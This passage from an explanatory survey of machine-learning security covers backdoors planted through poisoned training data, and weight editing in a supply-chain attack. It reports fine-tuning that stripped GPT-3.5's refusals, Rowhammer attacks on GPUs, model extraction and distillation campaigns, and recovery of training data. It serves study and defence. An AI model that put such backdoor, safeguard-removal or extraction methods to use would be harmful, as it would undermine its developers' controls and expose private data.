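Developers can record where each document came from and prefer sources they trust. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. But trusted sites also publish text written by strangers. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

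Filters can remove suspicious documents, but they have to miss very few. If an attacker gets 25,000 poisoned documents into a collection and a filter catches 99 per cent of them, 250 remain. A filter that looks for gibberish or chat transcripts would also miss the plain prose that worked best on the command-running agents.

Developers can also search the finished model for triggers. For each category an image model uses, they can look for the smallest patch that makes the model put every picture in that category. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor. Text is harder to search, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ different sequences of five tokens. Developers must also guess what bad behaviour to look for, and they may not suspect a trigger as ordinary as a file path when they find it. Cryptographers have proved that, under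 standard assumptions, no efficient test can find certain backdoors.

Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training text. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which proposes rewriting training text as a defence, notes that nobody yet knows an effective way to remove a learned backdoor from a deployed model. Retraining from scratch without the poison would work, but it would cost as much as the original training and require knowing which documents to leave out.

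Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they are carried out, as designers do to limit prompt injection. Ordinary software can block a command that downloads and runs a script, whatever triggered it. This check would not stop a model from recommending one company's cars or writing a program with a subtle flaw.

### Altering a finished model

An attacker with access to a finished model can alter its weights instead of poisoning its training data. Many companies download models that someone else trained. This exposes them to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts something the victim gets from a supplier.

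A model file may itself be dangerous, because some older formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the code runs when a user loads the file. A malicious file can therefore take over a computer before anyone uses the model. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, which removes this risk but doesn't show whether the weights are the right ones.

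In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated an attack on a model's weights by editing GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The editing method came from research into where networks store facts. The edit changed the model's accuracy on a standard test by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril then uploaded the model to a public site under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

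Checksums and signatures protect against this kind of swap. A checksum is a short code calculated from every byte of a file, and with a good method nobody can make a second file with the same code. The publisher can sign the code with a secret key, and users can then confirm who issued the file. Anyone who checked Mithril's model against a signature from EleutherAI would have found a mismatch. But a signature only confirms where a file came from. If the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text, the signed file still contains the backdoor.

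Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents. Training on harmless examples also weakened the safeguards, though less, so a customer can weaken them by accident.

A company that offers fine-tuning can screen the examples and test the altered model. It may still miss a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted in the same model through the same service, because that backdoor worked only when a trigger was present. Nobody can screen what users do with an open model after they download it. A signature doesn't help in that case, because the person who weakens the model is also the one who runs it.

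### Flipped bits

An attacker can change weights without touching the model's file. A computer loads the weights into memory, which stores each bit as an electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells disturbs the neighbouring rows and may turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, an effect called Rowhammer.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used a Rowhammer attack to flip eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor of the kind that runs many neural networks. Memory chips restore their charges every few hundredths of a second, so the attack had to fit at least 12,300 activations of a single row between one refresh and the next.

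The damage depends on which bit flips. The networks they attacked stored each weight in 16 bits, as

± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + m / 1024),

where E takes up five bits and m takes up ten. For a weight of 0.1, E is 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits makes E 27, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ and turns 0.1 into about 6,550. One such weight can swamp everything else the network calculates. Flipping the last bit of m changes the weight by only 0.00006.

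The measurements fit this arithmetic. A flip in the first bit of E reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image network, from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent. Flips in m reduced the accuracy of the five networks tested by at most 0.08 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on different weights, but after eight attempts the networks had already lost more than 99 per cent of their accuracy on average.

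This failure is unrelated to the training data, and understanding the network would not prevent it. The same fault could ruin the email filter, even though anyone can read its 57 weights. An engineer who inspected the weights afterwards would see what had gone wrong, but the filter would already have put mail in the wrong folder.

The attack works only if the attacker runs programs on the same graphics processor as the victim, as customers of a cloud service sometimes do, and error correction is off. Error correction stores extra bits with each block of data so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. It stopped the attack on the A6000, but took up about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. NVIDIA advised customers to switch it on.

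A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction was no longer enough. The attack hammers the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows, which divert the memory's built-in protection. On four models of NVIDIA card with error correction off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. When error correction is on, two flips in a block make the card shut down, which happened about once an hour on an A6000, and three can cause the hardware to make an undetected false repair.

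The researchers used such errors to take full control of the computer that held the card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack works on four cards with error correction on, but the researchers could turn error correction on only for the A6000. They did not measure any loss of accuracy in a model, but someone with full control of the computer could replace the model.

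The attack caused no bit flips on the newer cards the researchers tested, or on cards with HBM, the type of memory in NVIDIA's large data-centre chips. For vulnerable cards, they recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is activated. A cloud company can also give each customer a separate card, so that other customers can't access the victim's memory. Software can recalculate a checksum of the weights while the model runs, and reload them from a signed file if it has changed. Reloading doesn't correct any wrong answers the model gave between the flip and the next check.

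## Theft of models and of training data

A company can keep its model's weights on a private machine and still reveal much of their content through the answers it sells. Every answer depends on the weights, and the weights depend on the training records, so someone who asks enough questions may learn about both. Researchers call copying a model through its answers "model extraction".

### Solving for the weights

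Suppose the owner of the spam filter sells access to it online. A customer sends the 57 numbers that describe a message and gets back the probability p that it is spam. Logistic regression calculates p from the filter's score s as

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

and the customer can reverse the calculation:

s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A thief first sends 57 zeros. Every weight is multiplied by zero, so the score is just the constant b. An answer of 0.378 gives a score of about −0.5. Next the thief sets "free" to 1 and the rest to zero. An answer of 0.818 gives a score of 1.5, so the weight on "free" is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. Another 56 queries reveal the other weights, for a total of 58. A linear model with d weights and a constant has d + 1 unknowns, and each query supplies one equation.

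Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that d + 1 random inputs are almost always enough. They trained models in their own Amazon accounts and then copied them through the public interface. Copying a model that read handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Google's minimum price for such a service was then 50 cents per 1,000 queries, so copying the spam filter would have cost about 3 cents.

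The owner could return only the label, "spam" or "not spam". The thief can still look for inputs where the label flips. The score at these points must be zero, so each one still gives the thief an equation. Finding one takes many queries, because each answer only halves the range where the flip can be. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only labels needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model, but still produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs.

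A spammer with a copy of the filter can test messages against it in private and has white-box access from then on. Neither better training data nor a better understanding of the filter would have prevented the theft, and the filter's simple form makes it easy both to read and to steal.

### One layer of a language model

A large language model has billions of weights, and most of them interact in ways that no set of linear equations can capture. Its last step is linear, however. The earlier layers reduce the text so far to a list of h numbers, g(text), and the last layer multiplies that list by a table of weights W to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

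scores = W · g(text)

The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In one version of LLaMA, an open model, 4,096 numbers become 32,000 scores.

In a toy model where h is 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens, each response is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane because only two numbers can vary. Someone who collects a few responses can see that they lie on a plane, conclude that h is 2 and use the plane's tilt to learn about W. In a real model, too, every response after the first h is a combination of earlier ones.

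Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this attack against OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus to tokens they chose. By giving a large bonus to a few tokens at a time, the researchers could bring any token into the list and then subtract the bonus. They recovered the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

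The researchers recovered W only up to a linear mixing of its columns, because the scores alone don't determine that mixing. One layer is also a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, it would be about 131 million weights, or 2 per cent. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them.

### Copying by mass querying

A thief who only needs a good imitation of a model may not need its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when a company does it to a rival's model without permission, and in 2026 this became a dispute between governments.

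Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer. An ordinary customer might send any one of these prompts, but Anthropic saw tens of thousands of variations from coordinated accounts. The company also said that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

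The argument grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The White House said it had evidence that Moonshot had copied American models, and the Treasury threatened sanctions. A few days earlier, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to a new architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked actual evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

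At least one American laboratory has trained on a Chinese model's output. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it.

Two more accusations followed in September. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had made over 23 million exchanges between May and July, and had forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that the company's models produce before a final answer. OpenAI sends this reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form,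 and the software returns it with the next request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the operators took an encrypted block from one conversation and asked a model in another to reveal its contents. They made 16,000 such requests in two days. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but did not report how often the method worked.

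A company's logs can show who asked its model what, but not what a rival did with the answers, and the accusers have published little of these logs. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for naming Moonshot. Three US agencies have since backed the accusations in an advisory that names six Chinese companies, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. In October, anonymous sources said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had also trained on GPT-6 Astra, but IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted that nobody had independently published records to support this.

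The accusers disagree about how much imitation achieves. Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3 in public but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance, according to 李's report. A researcher quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) similarly argued that if training on another model's answers were enough, everyone could by now have caught up with K3 by training on its answers. Mass querying probably saves a capable laboratory time and money without making an incapable one capable.

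Providers can ban accounts, hide their models' reasoning and look for suspicious patterns. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said early evidence showed that its new safeguards cut the amount of data taken by 90 to 99 per cent. But providers still have to sell useful answers, and a more accurate model gives imitators better answers to copy.

### Guessing who was in the training data

Other attackers target a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If a clinic trained a model on patients with a certain disease, confirming that a patient's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

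Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, measured the danger with a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker guesses which. The attacker's advantage is

(share of members called members) − (share of outsiders called members).

Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and perfect knowledge gives almost exactly 1.

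Suppose a model is right on 99 per cent of its training records and 80 per cent of new ones. An attacker who guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model is right about it will guess this for 99 per cent of training records and 80 per cent of new ones. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these rates, 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, which is also the amount by which the model overfits.

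The same argument works for any loss that cannot exceed some maximum B. The attacker says "outsider" with probability L/B, where L is the model's loss on the record, and so says "member" with probability 1 − L/B. Averaging over members and over outsiders and then subtracting gives

advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B.

Overfitting is therefore enough to leak membership, and the attacker needs nothing more than the model's answers and the true labels.

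An advantage of 0.19 is less alarming than it may sound. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, this attacker would label 99 of them as members, along with 7,920 outsiders, so only about 1.2 per cent of those labels would be right. But this attack is crude. The best attacker could do at least as well, and a small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't limit how much better.

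One reason is that the gap between accuracy on training records and on new ones is an average. If a model has memorised one training record in 1,000, and would otherwise have got those records wrong, its accuracy is only 0.1 percentage points higher on training records than on new ones. But if one of the memorised records belongs to a patient with a rare condition, a right answer on it is close to proof that the record was in the training data.

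Yeom and colleagues also proved that a model can generalise well and still reveal almost completely which records it was trained on. In their attack, dishonest training software adds several fake records for each real one, using a secret key to determine their inputs and labels. Anyone with the key can work out the fake inputs for a person's record and query the model on them. If all the labels match, the record was in the training set. With two possible labels and ten fake records, a record outside the training set would match by chance about once in 1,000 times. When the researchers trained image networks this way, accuracy on ordinary images barely fell. A test set would miss this backdoor, as it misses others.

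### Text that models can recite

An attacker can sometimes extract training records themselves from a language model. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, and it can do this for a passage that appears repeatedly in the training data by storing the passage. Researchers say a model has memorised a text if it can reproduce a stretch of it too long to be a coincidence.

Deployed assistants can reproduce training text despite their safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on 14 books, typically by supplying the opening words and having the model continue. Most attempts produced part of the first chapter and then diverged from the real text. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced two whole books almost word for word, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Fourteen books are too few to estimate a general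 rate, and since most experiments ran only once, the models may have memorised more than the experiments extracted.

In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Developers can therefore reduce memorisation by removing duplicates. Duplicates of famous books are harder to remove, because people quote and repost the books across the web in slightly different forms.

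*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that larger models were generally more likely to reproduce a given passage. All the models it compared had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, which only the largest, Llama 2 70B, had begun to retain. The paper also shows that tests for exact copies can understate the risk of extraction. For one passage, the chance of a perfect copy was effectively zero, but the chance of a copy with at most five small differences was 86 per cent.

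Safeguards added after training may hide memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books, then gave them plot summaries from other books by the same author. The models produced long verbatim passages from those other books, which were not in the fine-tuning data. They must have learned the passages before the fine-tuning, and a customer with access to a fine-tuning service could extract them.

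Novels are convenient for such experiments because anyone can check the result. A model can store a telephone number or a medical note in the same way, and an attacker may obtain these details from the model's answers or, in some cases, from explanations of those answers.

### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single record can have much effect on the trained model. Take two training sets, S and S′, that differ in one record. A training procedure A, which involves some randomness, is ε-differentially private if for every set Y of possible models

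P[A(S) is in Y] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) is in Y].

A small ε means that the two training sets lead to nearly the same models with nearly the same probabilities, so an attacker can learn little from the finished model about which set produced it. Yeom and colleagues proved that a membership attack's advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1. This limit is 0.105 when ε = 0.1, but it is 6.4 when ε = 2, which rules out nothing because an advantage is never more than 1.

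Even ε = 2 can protect a secret well. Suppose one training record contains a random six-digit code. A model that never saw the code would produce it by luck one time in a million. A private model that did see it can produce it at most e², or 7.4, times as often, which is still less than once in 100,000. If ten records contain the code, the factor of e² applies once for each record and grows to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which makes the guarantee worthless. Developers who train privately therefore still need to remove duplicates.

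To provide the guarantee, the training procedure calculates how each record would change the weights and scales down any change above a fixed limit. It then adds up the changes for a batch of records and adds enough random noise to mask any one of them. Both steps reduce accuracy. The limit suppresses rare and extreme examples, which Halder and colleagues, in their work on poisoning, suggested carry useful information. It also restricts what a model can learn from a fact that appears in only one document, because the procedure cannot distinguish such a fact from a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a related drawback, false statements.

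How much the noise distorts the result depends on the amount of data. If the noise is as large as the most one record can contribute, averaging over 100 records reduces it to a hundredth of that size, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to a ten-thousandth. Large batches therefore help, but they take more computation. In a small collection, they also reuse the same records more often, and each use reveals a little more, so the procedure has to add more noise to keep the same ε.

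Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), with 1 billion parameters, was at its release the largest language model with public weights to be trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, apart from a tiny allowed probability of failure. Google found no exact or approximate copies of training text in its output when it tested for them, while ordinary Gemma models did reproduce some. But VaultGemma was less capable than models without such a guarantee. Google compared its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, a gap that a company wanting to sell a leading model would find hard to accept.

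### Where more data helps

A shortage of data makes these leaks worse, because a model trained on few examples tends to overfit, and overfitting gives the attacker an advantage. If ten times as many records narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 19 percentage points to 2, the simple attack's advantage would fall from 0.19 to 0.02. The shortage also makes defence harder, because a small hospital that trains privately has to accept more noise than a national health service would. Languages may show the same pattern. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which, among similar languages, models tended to memorise more text from those with less training data.

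The extra records have to be new and different, since more copies of the old ones increase memorisation. Adding them also exposes the people they belong to. Developers who collect more text usually train a larger model on it, which can store more. A million additional records of common illnesses may also do little to protect a patient whose record resembles no one else's.

The amount of training data makes no difference to theft of the model itself. Solving for the spam filter's weights takes 58 queries whether the filter was trained on 4,601 messages or 4 billion.

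## Would more data make models secure?

The case for treating security as a data problem depends on two premises: that attackers succeed by finding inputs a model gets wrong, and that models get inputs wrong because they have learned from too few examples. If both are true, enough examples would leave attackers nothing to find.

The first premise fails for several attacks. An attacker can steal a filter by solving for its weights, or flip a bit in a computer's memory, even if the filter makes no mistakes. The premise does hold for evasion, so evasion is the fairest test of the second premise. "More data" here means more clean examples of ordinary inputs. Developers can still use these for adversarial training, because making attacked versions of them takes computation but no new data.

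### Four explanations for fragile models

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four possible reasons why every known type of model is open to evasion:

1. No robust model exists for the task.
2. A robust model exists, but finding it takes too many examples.
3. A modest number of examples contains enough information, but finding the robust model takes too much computation.
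4. A robust model is within reach, and nobody has found the right training method yet.

More data would help only if a shortage of examples is the real obstacle.

A robust model probably exists for everyday tasks such as recognising photographs, because people can do them. People make mistakes too, but a slight change to the pixels rarely makes them mistake a horse for a ship. The two-spheres task also has a simple robust solution, although a search could find inputs that neural networks got wrong. A model can add up the squares of an input's numbers to get its distance from the centre, which determines which sphere it lies on.

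Bubeck and colleagues also found evidence against a severe shortage of examples. Suppose a developer has a list of N candidate models, one of which has a robust error of δ. The developer attacks every candidate on every example and keeps the one that does best. To end up with a robust error of at most δ + δ′, the developer needs a number of examples of the order of

((δ + δ′) / δ′²) · log N.

Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of examples needed. A list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates would require thousands of examples, multiplied by a factor for the accuracy required, which is manageable. But 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has more than 3,000 digits, so no computer could try every candidate. The researchers extended the result to data that a neural network could generate from random numbers, a rough stand-in for photographs.

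### When robustness takes more examples

Even if a model needs only a manageable number of examples to be secure, that number can be much larger than ordinary accuracy requires. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a simple task. Each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs of one class scatter around a centre θ and those of the other around −θ, with a standard deviation of σ in every number. The entries of θ are typically about 1 or −1. If σ is larger than 1, any single number is weak evidence of the class, but thousands of them together identify it.

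Suppose d = 10,000 and σ = 5. A linear model is trained on one example of the first class, using the example's 10,000 numbers as its weights. Its score on a new input is on the correct side of zero by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the model makes almost no mistakes.

An attacker may now change every number by up to 0.25, which can move the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Most of each weight is noise from the single example, and the absolute values add up to about 40,700. The attacker can therefore move the score by about 10,200. This cancels the average lead, so the model fails on about half of the attacked inputs.

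If the learner averages four examples, the noise in each weight halves. The average lead is still 10,000, but the weights' absolute values add up to about 21,500, so the attacker can move the score by about 5,400. The robust error drops to well under 1 per cent. On ordinary inputs, the noise in the weights mostly cancels out, so one example was enough to classify them. An attacker, however, can push in the direction of every noisy weight at once.

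Schmidt and colleagues proved the general result. One example is enough for a standard error below 1 per cent, provided σ is no more than a constant times d^(1/4). For the same robust error, the number of examples is of the order of

ε²√d,

where ε is the largest change the attacker may make to each number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, this is 0.0625 × 100 = 6.25, multiplied by a constant that the paper does not specify. If ε is 0.025 or less, one example is still enough. Inputs with four times as many numbers need twice as many examples.

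No training method can do much better. With fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, every method produces a model whose robust error is about one half on average, the same as that of a model that always gives the same answer.

Experiments with photographs supported the same conclusion. The researchers adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified nearly all its training photographs correctly, but only 47 per cent of test photographs. It classified about 87 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly, so it had overfitted mainly in its resistance to attack. In a separate experiment, as the researchers added training photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

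The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the model. In a second task, every number in an input is either 1 or −1. Linear models again need many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. But a model that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 needs no extra examples for robustness, because rounding undoes small changes. In images of handwritten digits, nearly all pixels are black or white, and a similar rounding step made networks that read them much more robust with the same data. Rounding gives real protection on these images, but on photographs, where many pixels lie close to a threshold, it mostly hides the gradient.

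Where robustness does take more examples, many of them can do without labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, started from the fact that

robust error ≤ standard error + share of inputs whose answer an allowed change can alter.

Measuring the last term requires no labels, since it depends only on whether the model's answer changes. In the task with two centres, the researchers proved that one labelled example is enough if the learner also has on the order of d unlabelled ones. The unlabelled inputs form two clouds, which the learner can use to find the line joining their centres. The labelled example then shows which end of the line belongs to which class.

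This takes more examples in total, on the order of d instead of √d, but unlabelled pictures are easy to collect. Zhai and colleagues report that Uesato and colleagues added unlabelled pictures from a larger collection to CIFAR-10 and beat the best robust accuracy of the time. A shortage of data is therefore a cause of fragility in image models, and developers have reduced it.

### Enough information, too much computation

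Bubeck and colleagues also constructed a task on which extra data would not help most training methods. A simple weighted sum can learn to do the task accurately, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a model that resists large changes to its input. But the researchers proved that a broad class of training methods would take an exponential number of steps to find a model that resists even small changes.

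These methods learn from averages over the examples, as logistic regression and the usual training of neural networks do. The proof holds even when those averages are far more precise than any realistic dataset could supply. Collecting more examples makes the averages more precise, so it would not remove the difficulty.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) starts from a related task that is easier to picture. Every input is a string of bits, and the first bit is the label. If the label is 1, the remaining bits are random. If the label is 0, they come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random.

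A handful of examples is enough to teach a model to read the first bit, and it will then never be wrong on ordinary inputs. If an attacker sets that bit to 0, the model must instead tell pseudorandom bits from random ones, and cryptographers design generators so that no feasible computation can do this. Someone with unlimited time could do it by checking every string the generator can produce, because a generator that stretches 100 bits into 200 can produce at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible strings.

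That task has a practical robust solution only if the attacker changes just a few bits and the solver knows a secret about the generator. Error-correcting codes add redundant bits so that a reader can repair damaged ones. Degwekar and colleagues used these codes to build tasks with practical solutions that tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient training method can find those solutions. The researchers also described tasks for which every robust model is too slow to use.

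These constructions refute the general claim that enough data always makes a robust model attainable, but they are poor evidence about photographs or email. Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task with a practical robust solution that is hard to learn would supply the basic ingredient of a secret code. They would be very surprised if sorting pictures supplied one, and suggest that for natural tasks the right training method exists but nobody has found it. However, they call a task "hard to learn" only if one attack defeats every efficiently learned model, so a natural task could be difficult in a weaker way without having any use in cryptography.

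### Patterns that predict but break

Another objection to the data argument is that a model may be fragile because it has learned something true. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right answer but can easily be reversed by an attacker.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number f(x) calculated from an input x. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Suppose a measure of fine texture averages 0.1 for cats, labeled 1, and −0.1 for dogs, labeled −1, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. The average of y · f(x) is 0.1 on ordinary photographs and −0.4 under attack, so the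 feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training still rewards a model for using it because it helps classify unaltered photographs.

To test whether such features exist, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. A photograph that any person would call a dog might now be labelled "cat", and the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained new networks on this collection and tested them on unaltered photographs. A network that had learned nothing would score about 10 per cent.

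| Training photographs | Accuracy on normal photographs |
|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3% |
| Altered by a fixed rule, such as all dogs to cats | 43.7% |

The fixed rule makes the test especially hard, because everything a person can see in the picture points to the wrong label. The networks still did far better than chance, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 96.6, 87.9 and 64.4 per cent.

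The researchers also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that was fairly accurate even under attack. It was more robust than a network trained the same way on the original set, even though the new set contained less information.

Fragile patterns also help explain why attacks on one model often fool another. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained models tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned best from the altered photographs were also fooled most often by attacks made for another model.

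If this account is right, collecting more photographs of the same kind would only add examples in which the fragile patterns hold. The remedy is to train the model for something other than ordinary accuracy, as adversarial training does. Photographs in which the patterns fail come from attacks, so their absence from the collection is not a shortage of the clean data that the argument is about.

The account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. More training data might well remove some of them.

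### An accuracy cost that data may not remove

A model that stops using fragile patterns loses the accuracy they provided on ordinary inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can increase this loss. They compared linear models with and without adversarial training on unattacked inputs from two classes scattered around opposite centres.

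Suppose one number in the input averages μ for one class and −μ for the other, and an attacker can change it by up to ε. If ε is larger than μ, the attacker can reverse its relationship to the class, so a robust model should ignore it. With few examples, the number may by chance look more predictive than it is, and adversarial training may give it some weight. With many examples, adversarial training correctly sets that weight to zero, which raises the model's loss on ordinary inputs. A standard model keeps using the number, so more data never closes the gap between the two models' losses on those inputs.

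If ε is smaller than μ, the gap first grows and later shrinks. It can keep growing for any number of examples if ε is close enough to μ. With μ = 1, a standard deviation of 2 and ε = 0.9, the theorem implies that the gap grows for at least the first 18 examples.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied the robust model's own loss instead of the gap. Every additional example lowered the loss when the attacker was weak, but with a stronger attacker, more data could lower the loss, then raise it, then lower it again. When the attacker was strong enough to reverse the clue, more data kept raising the loss after an early stage.

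Both papers show that some of the accuracy a developer gives up for security may be permanently lost. They do not show that more data makes a model easier to attack, because they measure performance on ordinary inputs. Their models are also very simple, and the loss function they mostly use rewards greater confidence without limit.

### What scaling has achieved

Developers have tested the data argument at scale, mostly on CIFAR-10. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models and compared the most robust ones at each level of computation. Robust accuracy grew roughly as

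accuracy = C × (computation)^0.01.

Ten times as much computation multiplies the accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise a score of 70 per cent to 71.6 per cent. Using artificial images as extra training data was among the choices that mattered most, along with the loss function and the size of the model.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked at data more directly in 2024. They used other AI models to generate up to 100 million images for each training run in their main study, and fitted the loss under attack with

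loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, E, α and β are fitted numbers, and B and E also depend on how realistic the images are. More data reduces only the middle term. With perfectly realistic images and 10²⁵ operations of computing, one version of the formula gives a loss of 0.53, of which E accounts for 0.48. Larger models and more images could remove only the other tenth or so.

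The formula did help the researchers use data better. The previous best model had 267 million weights, which the formula implied was too many for the number of images it had trained on. A model with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one percentage point higher.

But the same analysis predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, about what people would score. Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. Progress since then has been slow, as predicted, with the best published score rising by little more than one percentage point. The prediction assumes current methods, so a better training method could still prove it wrong.

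Language models are trained on much more data than image models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as Pythia. The main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text.

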